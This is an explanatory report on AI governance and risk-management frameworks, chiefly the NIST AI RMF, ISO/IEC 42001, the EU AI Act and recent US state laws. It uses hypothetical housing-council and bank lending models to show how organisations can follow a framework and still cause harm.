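# AI governance and risk-management frameworks and the organisational failures they leave open

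## What are AI risk-management frameworks, and what counts as an organisational failure?

An AI risk-management framework is a structured set of principles, guidance, standards or legal duties for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, standards bodies and AI companies write them, mostly for organisations such as a bank that scores loan applicants with a model, a hospital that ranks patients for extra care, or a software firm that sells to both. They range from a page of broad values to more than a hundred articles of law. Nearly all of them are based on the idea that an organisation can work out in advance much of what might go wrong with a system, decide what to do about it, and keep checking the system once it is in use.

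### Five kinds of framework

The kinds differ mainly in what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

- Statements of principle name values and leave the methods open. An example is the AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, which has 47 adherents to its five values-based principles.
- Voluntary guidance goes on to practical tasks, as in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for organisations of any size and sector.
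- Certifiable management-system standards contain requirements that an outside auditor can check. The first for AI was ISO/IEC 42001, from ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization.
- Binding law creates duties that authorities can enforce, and the European Union's AI Act does this for companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems in the EU.
- Developers' own safety policies are commitments that AI companies write for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and in it tied stricter safeguards to rising model capabilities.

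The boundaries between frameworks are not sharp. The OECD's principles have no legal force, but *OECD updates AI principles* (Cuatrecasas, 2024) notes that they represent a political commitment by the countries that adhere to them. EU lawmakers also adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word, and NIST takes its definition of risk management from ISO.

Certification is the easiest of the five to misread. A certificate is evidence about how an organisation runs itself, not proof that a particular model is safe. ISO describes its standard as addressing policies and procedures across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". DQS, which sells certification, describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance, and ISO (2025) has issued a separate standard for the auditors.

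Several of the texts are also changing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's Act in July 2026. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the AI RMF called "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". SI stands for "super intelligence", but the framework's subject has not changed. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reports that a presidential order in September told US agencies to write SI in place of AI.

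### Why organisations adopt them

Some organisations adopt a framework because the law requires it, and others because they expect a regulator to examine them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. A bank that knows what the examiners will look for has good reason to organise itself along the same lines.

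Organisations that are not required to adopt a framework still have commercial reasons to do so. ISO's help pages list regulatory compliance, stakeholder trust and managing reputational risk among the benefits of ISO/IEC 42001, and its sales page adds cost savings. ISO earns money from the standard, so this is partly advertising, but the motives are plausible. Many people in these organisations also want to avoid hurting anyone.

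Most of the commercial and regulatory reasons for adopting a framework concern what an organisation can show outsiders. This is useful because a regulator or customer can hardly check what nobody has written down. It also means that an organisation can get much of the benefit of adopting a framework before anyone knows whether its systems do less harm.

### The risk-management cycle

Most frameworks build on a cycle that is older than AI. Its best-known form is in ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard that ISO first issued in 2009. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the steps, a town council receives 10,000 applications a year for emergency housing and buys a model that sorts them into urgent and not urgent.

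The council begins by setting the context: what the model is for, which laws apply, whom its outputs will affect, and how much error is tolerable. It then identifies risks. The most obvious is that the model marks a family in danger as not urgent. To assess that risk, the council needs to know how likely the error is and how much damage it does. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and the EU AI Act has nearly the same definition. If tests show that 2 in every 100 applications are urgent ones that the model marks as not urgent, the council should expect about 200 such errors a year. It can then ask how a household is affected by being wrongly made to wait.

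Many organisations multiply likelihood by severity to get a single score, though NIST's definition doesn't require this. The method gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths the same score as one certain death, which hides how different the two risks are.

Next the council treats the risk. It can drop the project, remove the source of the risk, make the error rarer, limit its harm (for instance, with a quick appeal), share the cost with an insurer or the vendor, or knowingly keep the risk. The risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk. Finally, the council monitors the system and returns to an earlier step when something changes. Monitoring is especially important for AI because, as NIST acknowledges, there is no consensus on robust ways to measure these risks, and laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation.

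ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. In practice, the objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk. A wrongful refusal is therefore a risk to the council if housing people in danger is one of its objectives, or if a lawsuit or scandal would interfere with another objective. Otherwise, the council can leave the refusal out of its analysis. NIST partly guards against this by listing who and what can be harmed, including individuals, communities and the environment.

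### Who sets the risk and who bears it

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to bear. NIST ties it to the organisation's objectives and states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe" it. Laws and industry norms may set limits, and where no guidelines exist, NIST leaves the organisation to define a reasonable level. However, NIST says that where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

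It makes sense to leave the level of acceptable risk open, because a film recommender and a model that reads cancer scans can't sensibly share one. But the word "bear" is ambiguous, because the organisation that accepts a risk may not be the one harmed by it. If the council decides that it can live with 200 wrongful refusals a year, the people it refuses are the ones who wait in unsafe flats. NIST acknowledges that residual risk directly affects end users and the individuals and communities around a system.

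The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, in this case the software company, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the council. A company that builds and uses its own hiring model is both. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the AI Act's terms, the nearest term to developer is "provider". It also covers an organisation that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name.

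Like the work, knowledge about a system is split between its developer and its deployer. NIST observes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The software company may never have heard of the council's backlog, and the council may not know what data the model was trained on.

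Affected people are those whose lives a system's outputs change, whether or not they use it. The caseworkers who read the model's output are its end users, while the applicants are affected people who may never learn that a model exists. NIST's *Appendix A* has a similarly broad category, which includes anyone directly or indirectly affected by a system or by a decision based on its output. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses the phrase "affected persons", for example in its definition of AI literacy, but does not define it in Article 3. An earlier negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, did define it and included groups as well as individuals.

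### Organisational failure and model failure

Suppose the housing model works as well in service as it did in tests. During a trial, caseworkers could overrule it, and they caught three-quarters of the urgent cases it missed, often because the file contained a letter that the model never received. After the launch, the backlog grows and managers tell staff never to overrule the model. About 150 more households a year now wait in places they should have left, even though the model's error rate has not changed.

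The council had trial results that counted against the managers' rule. The rule was not unreasonable in principle, since caseworkers have favourites and bad days, and a model that treats similar files alike may well do better on average. But NIST warns that people often perceive AI systems as more objective than humans, "whether correct or not".

An organisational failure is a harm caused at least partly by how an organisation sets goals, passes on information, assigns authority or checks itself, and not only by a faulty model. In a pure model failure, the fault is in the model itself, as when an update introduces an obscure defect and the housing model begins to miss five times as many urgent cases. A rough test is to ask what would have prevented the harm. Giving caseworkers back their authority would have spared most of the 150 households without any change to the model. A better model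 would have helped too, but the harm still counts as organisational because the organisation only has to be one of the causes. The bad update would also be an organisational failure if a tester had reported the defect and nobody with the power to halt the release had read the report.

An organisation's decision to release a product is not enough to make a defect an organisational failure. Otherwise the category would be too wide, since it would cover every failure of a released model. The definition should exclude a defect that careful testing could not have found and that the organisation corrected promptly. Investigators will still disagree about borderline cases, partly because hindsight makes almost any defect look findable.

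Researchers who study accidents in other industries have seen this pattern for decades. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on disasters in nuclear power, aviation and finance to argue that accidents can happen even when every component works to specification. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model distinguishes between two classes.) They argue that responsible design requires good model test scores, but that these scores do not establish that the deployed system is safe. They selected the disasters for their lessons, so the cases can show that such accidents happen but not how often.

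Even so, the argument means that an organisation has to examine more than the machine. NIST and EU lawmakers both define an AI system as machine-based, though NIST adds that such systems are "inherently socio-technical". The households were harmed by the system-in-use, which is the model together with the workflow, staff, incentives and oversight around it.

### Three senses of value alignment

Value alignment is the degree to which the purposes a system is built and used for match the values it ought to serve. People use the phrase in at least three senses, and a system can be aligned in one sense but not in another.

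Engineers usually mean that a model's behaviour matches its designers' intent. The housing model meets that standard if the intent was to sort files with a known error rate. Executives and compliance staff more often mean that a system matches the organisation's stated values. If the council has publicly promised to put families in danger first, its system-in-use fails by that standard, because the rule against overruling prevents the council from keeping that promise. If its stated priority was to clear the backlog cheaply, the same system passes. The third sense is that the system serves the people it affects. It plainly does not serve the 150 households, whatever the council has promised.

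An AI system can fail by one standard while arguably meeting another. Kroll and colleagues describe a US healthcare model for allocating care to high-risk patients, which used the cost of each patient's past care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how much care they needed. It failed those patients and also violated the values of its developers, who had been explicitly worried about bias. Whether it matched their intent depends on whether intent means the measure they chose, which was cost, or their purpose, which was to find the sickest people. Testing the model against cost data would not have exposed the problem.

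The third sense is difficult to apply because affected people want different things. Applicants for emergency housing compete for the same flats, so a rule that serves one family better may push another down the list. "Aligned with human values" therefore means little unless someone specifies which humans. The AI RMF's opening summary similarly refers to aligning decisions with "intended aim and values" in a sentence that does not specify whose.

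Whether an organisation can follow a framework fully and still fail depends partly on what counts as following it. If a framework leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, the answer is trivially yes, because the council can record that 200 wrongful refusals a year are acceptable, monitor them diligently, and meet every requirement while the harm continues. The answer is trivially no if following a framework includes achieving every good outcome it is meant to produce, since any serious harm would then prove that somebody didn't follow it. The question is harder when an organisation carries out the tasks in good faith and a harm it never meant to accept happens anyway. NIST seems to expect some of these cases. It writes that risk management works only where an organisation has suitable accountability, roles, culture and incentives, and that "use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these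 changes".

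## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask an organisation to do?

In the AI RMF, NIST asks an organisation to do four things: set up rules and responsibilities for managing AI risk, work out what each system is for and whom it could hurt, test the system, and act on the results. NIST breaks these functions down into 72 smaller outcomes and lets each organisation choose which to pursue.

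Congress directed NIST to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency then issued a formal request for information, held three large workshops and many small meetings, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, dates the release to 26 January 2023 and calls the process "consensus-driven". Consensus drafting tends to produce wording that few participants strongly object to, which may partly explain why so much of the framework is general.

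### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

Before setting out tasks for an organisation, NIST (2023) lists seven characteristics that would make an AI system trustworthy. The example here is a hypothetical bank that receives 20,000 personal loan applications a year and wants to buy a model that scores each applicant's chance of repaying.

- Valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires and goes on doing it. The bank's scores should predict repayment among the people who apply now, and not only among the borrowers in the vendor's old data.
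- Safe: under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. For a loan model the main danger is to household finances.
- Secure and resilient: the system withstands attacks and unexpected events, or at least fails gracefully. A fraudster shouldn't be able to raise a score by learning which boxes to tick.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can find out about it and its outputs, which they often need to do before they can contest a mistake.
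- Explainable and interpretable: explainability concerns how the system reached an output, and interpretability concerns what the output means to the person using it. A loan officer needs to know both what a score of 610 stands for and what lowered it.
- Privacy-enhanced: the system protects people's confidentiality and their control over information about themselves. NIST warns that AI can infer private facts that nobody disclosed, as a model might infer an illness from a customer's spending.
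- Fair, with harmful bias managed: NIST treats these as different things. A model could give balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be unfair to a blind applicant who can't use the bank's online form.

The characteristics can conflict. A more complicated model may predict repayment better but leave loan officers unable to explain a refusal. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but can't settle it, because the answer depends on "the values at play in the relevant context", though it doesn't say whose values. It asks only that the organisation resolve the trade-off openly and be able to justify its choice.

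NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which seems to conflict with trading one characteristic for another. If the bank gives up explainability to gain accuracy, and explainability was already the system's weakest characteristic, then by this standard the system has become less trustworthy. An organisation could reconcile the two statements by requiring a minimum level of each relevant characteristic and allowing trade-offs above it, but NIST sets no such minimums and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

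### Functions, categories and subcategories

The second part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists the tasks. It divides each of the four functions into categories, and each category into subcategories, which are the smallest numbered outcomes.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 6 | 19 | Sets policies, roles, training and culture for all its AI work |
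| MAP | 5 | 18 | Establishes what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect |
| MEASURE | 4 | 22 | Tests the system before launch and monitors it afterwards |
| MANAGE | 4 | 13 | Decides whether to proceed, treats the risks and responds to incidents |

GOVERN applies across the organisation, while the other three functions mostly apply to one system at a time. NIST expects most users to start with GOVERN, move to MAP and then to MEASURE or MANAGE, and revisit earlier work as circumstances change.

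Subcategory MAP 1.5 reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." This describes a finished state without specifying who determines the tolerances, on what evidence, or how high they may be. Most of the 72 subcategories have a similar form, so the organisation has to work out who should do what. GOVERN 2.3 is one exception, because it makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk.

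About half of the subcategories call for the organisation to document something. Documents are useful because a written test result can reach people who weren't present and makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance later. But the wording of a subcategory often covers only documenting a risk, not reducing it.

NIST also publishes a more detailed online companion, the Playbook. For each subcategory, it gives background, suggested actions, questions for the organisation to answer in writing, and further reading. For example, NIST's *Govern* chapter expands on GOVERN 1.3, which concerns how much risk management a system needs. It suggests, among other things, using a single scale, such as red, amber and green, for the likelihood-times-severity scores of all the organisation's systems. The Playbook is voluntary too, and an organisation can use whichever parts it finds useful.

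### How a bank might work through the functions

The bank starts with GOVERN 1.6, which calls for an organisation to have mechanisms for inventorying its AI systems and to resource them according to its priorities. In the Playbook, NIST is much more concrete and describes a database that can hold each system's documentation, its incident response plan and the names of the people responsible for it. Staff should be able to look up when a model was last refreshed, or how many users the bank's models affect. NIST prefers the inventory to cover every system, or at minimum the high-risk ones.

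Suppose the bank counts 40 models and discovers that the risk department didn't know about one of them, which the marketing department uses to choose who receives loan offers. That discovery alone would justify the inventory, because nobody can manage the risks of a system they don't know about. Banks have a head start because, as NIST notes, inventories are a common part of traditional model risk management. The Playbook's references include guidance on the subject from US bank supervisors.

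Next the bank applies GOVERN 2.3 and makes its chief risk officer responsible for the loan model. This helps if the officer reads the test results and has the authority to refuse a launch. But NIST doesn't spell out what taking responsibility involves, so a bank could claim to have met the subcategory by having the officer sign a form without reading it.

For MAP 1.1, which covers purpose and context, the bank then has to write down the model's intended purpose, its expected users, the laws that apply, the settings in which staff will use it, its possible good and bad effects, and the assumptions behind all of this. The purpose can be hard to state because the bank might want fewer defaults, faster decisions, or more loans to creditworthy people whom its old rules turned away. These aims call for different cut-off scores, and a team that doesn't choose between them will probably end up with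 whichever aim the vendor had in mind.

MAP 2.3 also covers the selection of data, including whether the data are representative. The vendor has repayment records only for people who received loans, so its data can't show whether the people lenders refused would have repaid. Under MAP 3.2 the bank examines the costs of errors, including non-monetary costs, so it should consider what a wrongful refusal does to an applicant as well as what a default does to the bank.

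NIST says that after MAP, an organisation should know enough for "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The timing is sensible because the bank hasn't yet signed a contract or retrained its staff, so it can still stop easily. It can also ask whether a simple scoring formula would do nearly as well. NIST mentions this decision in the explanatory text around the 72 subcategories but doesn't make it one of them, so a team working only from the numbered list could miss it.

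The bank decides to continue and moves to MEASURE 2.11, the subcategory on fairness and bias. It tests the model on 2,000 past borrowers whose repayment outcomes it knows, 1,000 from each of two demographic groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 900 | 800 |
| Borrowers the model would approve | 875 | 625 |
| Approved borrowers who defaulted | 35 (4%) | 25 (4%) |
| Repaying borrowers the model would refuse | 60 of 900 (7%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |

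The bank's sales manager could argue that the model is fair because approval means the same thing in both groups, with 4% of approved borrowers defaulting in each. A member of group B could argue that it is unfair because a reliable borrower in that group is nearly four times as likely to be turned away as one in the other group. Both are right about the numbers, and the bank has to decide which number matters more.

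NIST doesn't choose a fairness measure for the bank. It says standards of fairness are hard to define because perceptions differ between cultures and can shift with the application. The law doesn't fully settle the choice either. The Playbook notes that legal context affects the application of tests for disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral. It adds that some corrections that use demographic data could themselves conflict with bans on intentional discrimination.

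The more important gap is that MEASURE 2.11 sets no minimum standard of fairness. It covers evaluating fairness and documenting the results, so the bank has satisfied it as soon as it files the table. By contrast, under MEASURE 2.6, on safety, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the risk tolerance. The organisation sets that tolerance itself, but it can still fail to meet it.

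Who ran the bank's test also matters. MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. Since the vendor built this model, almost any expert at the bank qualifies, including an analyst in the lending division whose bonus depends on the launch. NIST says elsewhere in the Core that independent review can reduce conflicts of interest, but the wording of MEASURE 1.3 doesn't exclude this analyst.

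Under MANAGE 1.1, the bank then uses the results to determine whether the system achieves its purposes and whether deployment should proceed. No particular test result obliges it to stop deployment. If the bank wrote down "fewer defaults" as its purpose, the model may well pass. If it wrote "more loans to creditworthy people", the 200 refusals in group B are strong evidence against the model. The decision therefore depends heavily on what the bank wrote months earlier under MAP 1.1.

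Suppose the chief risk officer approves the launch on condition that loan officers review every application just below the cut-off. MANAGE 1.3 lists much the same treatments as the general risk-management cycle, and the bank has mitigated part of this risk and accepted the rest. It now needs a way to switch the model off if it performs in ways the bank did not intend (MANAGE 2.4) and a plan for monitoring, appeals and overrides (MANAGE 4.1). Under MANAGE 1.4, it also documents the remaining risks to organisations that acquire the system and to end users. The end users here are the loan officers, so this subcategory, read literally, leaves out the applicants, who bear most of the risk. Other parts of the framework do cover harm to applicants.

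The work still helped the bank find a forgotten model, learn about the 25% figure before launch rather than from a lawsuit, and give a named person the authority to act on it. A less careful bank might have looked only at the default rate. But a bank that found the same disparity, documented it and launched the model unchanged could also claim to have carried out MEASURE 2.11 and MANAGE 1.1.

### Why NIST leaves so much to the user

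The NIST framework is voluntary, and NIST says that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". An organisation may apply every subcategory or select from them according to its resources and capabilities. Once it has a governance structure in place, it can carry out the functions in any order. It also sets its own risk tolerance.

NIST gives several reasons for this. It wanted the framework to suit organisations of any size and sector, whatever they use AI for. It also wanted organisations with different capacities to be able to put it into practice, and the approach to adapt as the technology develops.

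These are good reasons. A firm with five employees doesn't have the staff to work on 72 separate outcomes, and would probably ignore the framework if NIST insisted on all of them. No single fairness test or level of acceptable risk would suit every use of AI. Detailed rules written in January 2023 would also have become outdated, given how much AI systems have changed since then.

The drawback of this flexibility is that an outsider learns very little when an organisation says it uses the AI RMF. One bank might mean that it has worked through all 72 subcategories, and another that it has adopted ten of them and skipped fairness testing. Fair-lending law might still require the second bank to test, and GOVERN 1.1 covers legal requirements, but that depends on the law and not on the framework. NIST could have reduced this problem without giving up flexibility by asking organisations to record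 which subcategories they left out and why. The Core contains no such outcome, and the nearest is MEASURE 1.1, under which an organisation documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure.

A customer or regulator who hears that a company follows the AI RMF should ask which subcategories it selected, who set its risk tolerance, and whether a test result has ever stopped or delayed a launch. Finding out how organisations use the freedom the framework gives them requires evidence of what they do, which the framework's text can't provide.

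### Profiles for particular uses

NIST fills in some of the missing detail through profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile, released on 26 July 2024, covers systems that produce new text, images or other content. According to NIST, it helps organisations identify the risks unique to generative AI and proposes actions to manage them in line with their goals and priorities. The bank wouldn't need the profile for a model that only produces a score, but it would if it added a chatbot to explain refusals, because the chatbot might invent a reason unrelated to the applicant's score.

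A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note describing the planned guidance. The finished profile is meant to point operators of systems such as power grids and water supplies to specific risk-management practices to consider when they use AI. It should be more specific than the Core, though "practices to consider" suggests that operators will keep much the same freedom to choose.

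### What weight the framework has in state law

The NIST framework is voluntary, but a state legislature can give it legal force by referring to it in a law. Texas did this in its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The state's attorney general enforces the act, and individuals can't sue under it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* gives the penalties as $10,000 to $200,000 per violation.

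The act protects a defendant that substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile "or another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A company whose system isn't generative could presumably rely on the AI RMF under the second option. The clause also refers to an internal review process, and Norton Rose Fulbright describe the protection as one for companies that discover potential violations through their own efforts, so it would be risky for a company to assume that adopting a framework on paper is enough. It is also unclear what it means to comply "substantially" with guidance that lets its users choose which parts to follow, and a Texas court may have to decide.

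Colorado has moved in the opposite direction by repealing and replacing its original AI Act, which required deployers to use reasonable care when AI systems made important decisions about consumers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers could demonstrate this care by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with the AI RMF. That was probably the most direct legal role any US state had given the framework, and older guides to AI compliance may still describe it as current.

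That changed on 14 May 2026, when Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 to replace the state's AI Act. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the new law removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences. The remaining provisions are mostly transparency and documentation duties, along with rights for consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

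Colorado's rewritten AI law covers lending decisions and drops the limited exemptions that various federally regulated entities had under the old act (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). If the hypothetical bank lends in Colorado, it may therefore owe applicants there more information than before, and its work on the AI RMF no longer gives it a statutory defence in the state.

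California and Montana refer to outside standards more loosely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* reports that California requires companies covered by its law to consider recognised standards and publish their approach to them. Montana requires deployers that use AI in critical infrastructure to implement a risk-management framework that takes outside standards into account. A company could satisfy either law with a framework other than NIST's.

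For a bank, federal supervision may matter more than any of these state laws. The OCC's framework for its examiners covers a system's defined purpose and permitted use, risk classification, human control, performance monitoring, and internal audit with independent challenge. Much of this overlaps with the bank's work under the AI RMF. An examiner who asks for the model's stated purpose will find it in the MAP 1.1 file, so the bank has a practical reason to write that file well.

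### The revision

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In a March 2026 slide presentation, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work. NIST released the draft successor on 9 December 2026 and is seeking public comment on it. The diagram accompanying the announcement keeps the four functions, so the basic structure seems likely to survive. Version 1.0 remains the finished text until NIST completes the revision, and NIST plans to update the Playbook only after that.

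The instruction bears most directly on GOVERN 3, a category that opens with the words "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Its first subcategory, GOVERN 3.1, calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about AI risk, and counts disciplines, experience and expertise as kinds of diversity alongside demographics. The other, GOVERN 3.2, covers policies that define people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them. If NIST deleted the whole category, it would also lose this unrelated provision on human oversight, though it could easily avoid that by moving GOVERN 3.2 elsewhere.

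Under MAP 1.2, the skills and capacities of the people who establish a system's context reflect "demographic diversity and broad domain and user experience expertise". If an editor removed "demographic diversity", the bank would still want to involve loan officers and debt counsellors, but the framework would no longer prompt it to ask whether anyone involved came from a group like group B. How much would be lost depends on whether such people notice problems that other experts miss. NIST originally argued that they do, or at least that a diverse team shares its assumptions more openly and so has more chances to identify problems.

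The effect on the framework's coverage of climate is less clear. MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models, but doesn't mention climate change. NIST could leave it unchanged on a narrow reading, since a data centre's water use is an environmental impact regardless of views on climate change. On a broad reading, the whole subcategory is an indirect reference to climate change.

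None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation, so that part of the instruction needn't change any of them. The instruction doesn't name fairness or bias either, so MEASURE 2.11 could stay as it is. But NIST explains fairness in version 1.0 as including "concerns for equality and equity", and an editor who searched for the word "equity" would find that explanation. If NIST kept the fairness test but removed the explanation of what fairness means, the bank would have even less guidance on how to read its table.

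The draft takes its new name from the White House's September order on the term "super intelligence", *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST has been changing its web pages to match, and one now credits its Information Technology Laboratory with more than 40 years of expertise in "SI-related research". The new name doesn't change the work for most users.

The Texas statute identifies the Generative AI Profile by its full title, which includes "Artificial Intelligence", and refers to the most recent version. If NIST rewrites the profile, the benchmark in Texas law may change without a vote in the legislature. If NIST also renames it, a defendant and the attorney general could disagree about whether the renamed document is a new version of the old one. Most companies could probably avoid that dispute by using another recognised framework.

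## How do the other widely used frameworks differ from NIST's?

The frameworks differ most in what happens to an organisation that doesn't follow them. NIST can't penalise anyone for ignoring the AI RMF, but a company can lose an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under the EU AI Act, the authorities can fine a company or take its product off the market. The frameworks differ less over who decides how much risk is acceptable, because nearly all of them leave most of that decision to the organisation that builds or uses the system.

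The table has two rows for the EU AI Act because the Act sets separate rules for high-risk systems (those with sensitive uses, such as credit scoring) and general-purpose models (such as those behind chatbots).

| Framework | What it governs | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Who checks | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | An organisation and its AI systems | The organisation | The organisation | Nothing, unless another law or a contract refers to the framework |
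| ISO/IEC 42001 | The way an organisation manages AI | The organisation | A certification company that the organisation pays | The organisation corrects the fault or loses its certificate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An AI system with a particular intended use | The provider at first, though an authority can disagree | Usually the provider before sale, and national authorities afterwards | Correction, withdrawal or a fine, once the duties apply |
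| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A model | The provider, which answers to the European Commission | The provider and the Commission's AI Office | Required changes, a fine or removal from the market |
| Developers' safety policies | A company's most capable models | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | Mostly public criticism, unless a law also applies |
| OECD and Singapore frameworks | Government policy and organisations' use of AI | Governments and organisations | Nobody in particular | No legal penalty |

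### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, as ISO 9001 does for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. Top management has to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation has to assess and treat risks, consider how its AI systems affect people and society, train its staff, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It also has to identify its "interested parties" and their requirements.

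A certificate means that an auditor found these processes in place and evidence that staff follow them. Suppose the hypothetical bank wants a certificate for the way it manages its 40 models. Its fairness test found a gap of about 18 percentage points between two demographic groups in how often the loan model would refuse reliable borrowers. If the bank's rules call for an investigation whenever the gap exceeds 10 points, and nobody investigated, the auditor should record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement). If the rules set the limit at 20 points, the bank has followed its process and the auditor has much less to object to, even though the model treats applicants the same way.

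The standard is stricter than the AI RMF in one respect. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs, recording where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The organisation has to write a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it needs and justifies leaving out any of the others. NIST has no equivalent. If a company is willing to share this statement, a customer would learn more from it than from the company's claim to follow the AI RMF.

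Certification audits run in two stages. First, the auditor reads the bank's policies, risk assessments and internal audit reports to see whether the bank is ready. Then the auditor interviews staff and follows a sample of cases through the records. For example, the auditor might pick five of the 40 models and ask who approved each one, on what evidence, and what happened when a tester reported a problem. The bank has to deal with any serious nonconformity before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year in that period, and the certification company can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the bank lets its processes lapse.

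Certification is a useful check, because someone from outside the bank has compared the documents with what staff do. But the bank chooses and pays the certification company. It also proposes the scope of the certificate, and might leave out the marketing department and its forgotten model. Customers should therefore read the scope before relying on a certificate.

Three companion standards support ISO/IEC 42001, but none sets a maximum level of risk. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts the general risk-management cycle in ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to assess a system's effects on individuals, groups and society, including when to do the assessment and what to record. Both only make recommendations, so an organisation can use them to meet ISO/IEC 42001 but can't be certified against them. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for certification companies, such as what their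 auditors must know about AI, which should make certificates from different companies more comparable.

### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. The next level is high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. Others have a use listed in Annex III, which covers CV-sorting software, credit scoring and access to essential public services. The bank's loan model would be high-risk in the EU, and the council's housing model very probably would be too. Most AI systems pose little or no risk, and the Act places few or no duties on them.

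Most of the duties fall on the provider, which in both examples is the software company that sells the model. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and update the analysis with data from monitoring.

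This is the usual risk-management cycle, but parts of it are stricter than anything in the AI RMF. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the latest amendments in the law's text, a provider has to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Controls and warnings are for the risks that remain. A provider therefore can't just record that it accepts a risk a feasible design change would remove. It also has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. If the loan model's vendor tests for fairness, it has to decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

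The Act doesn't supply those thresholds, however. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after the measures "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges. The provider has to judge first, since it runs the process. An authority could later reject that judgment, a possibility that a company using only the AI RMF doesn't face.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. In the housing example, most of the extra harm came from the managers' rule against overruling the model. The software company could warn against such a rule in its instructions, but it couldn't stop the managers from making it. Much of this risk is therefore outside the company's risk management system.

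The duties on human oversight address the problem more directly. Article 14 requires the provider to supply a system that the people overseeing it can understand, including its limits and output, and can override and stop. The system must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A housing model that gave caseworkers no way to change a ranking would fail this test, but one with an override button could pass even if managers forbade anyone to press it, because Article 14 concerns how the provider designs and supplies the system.

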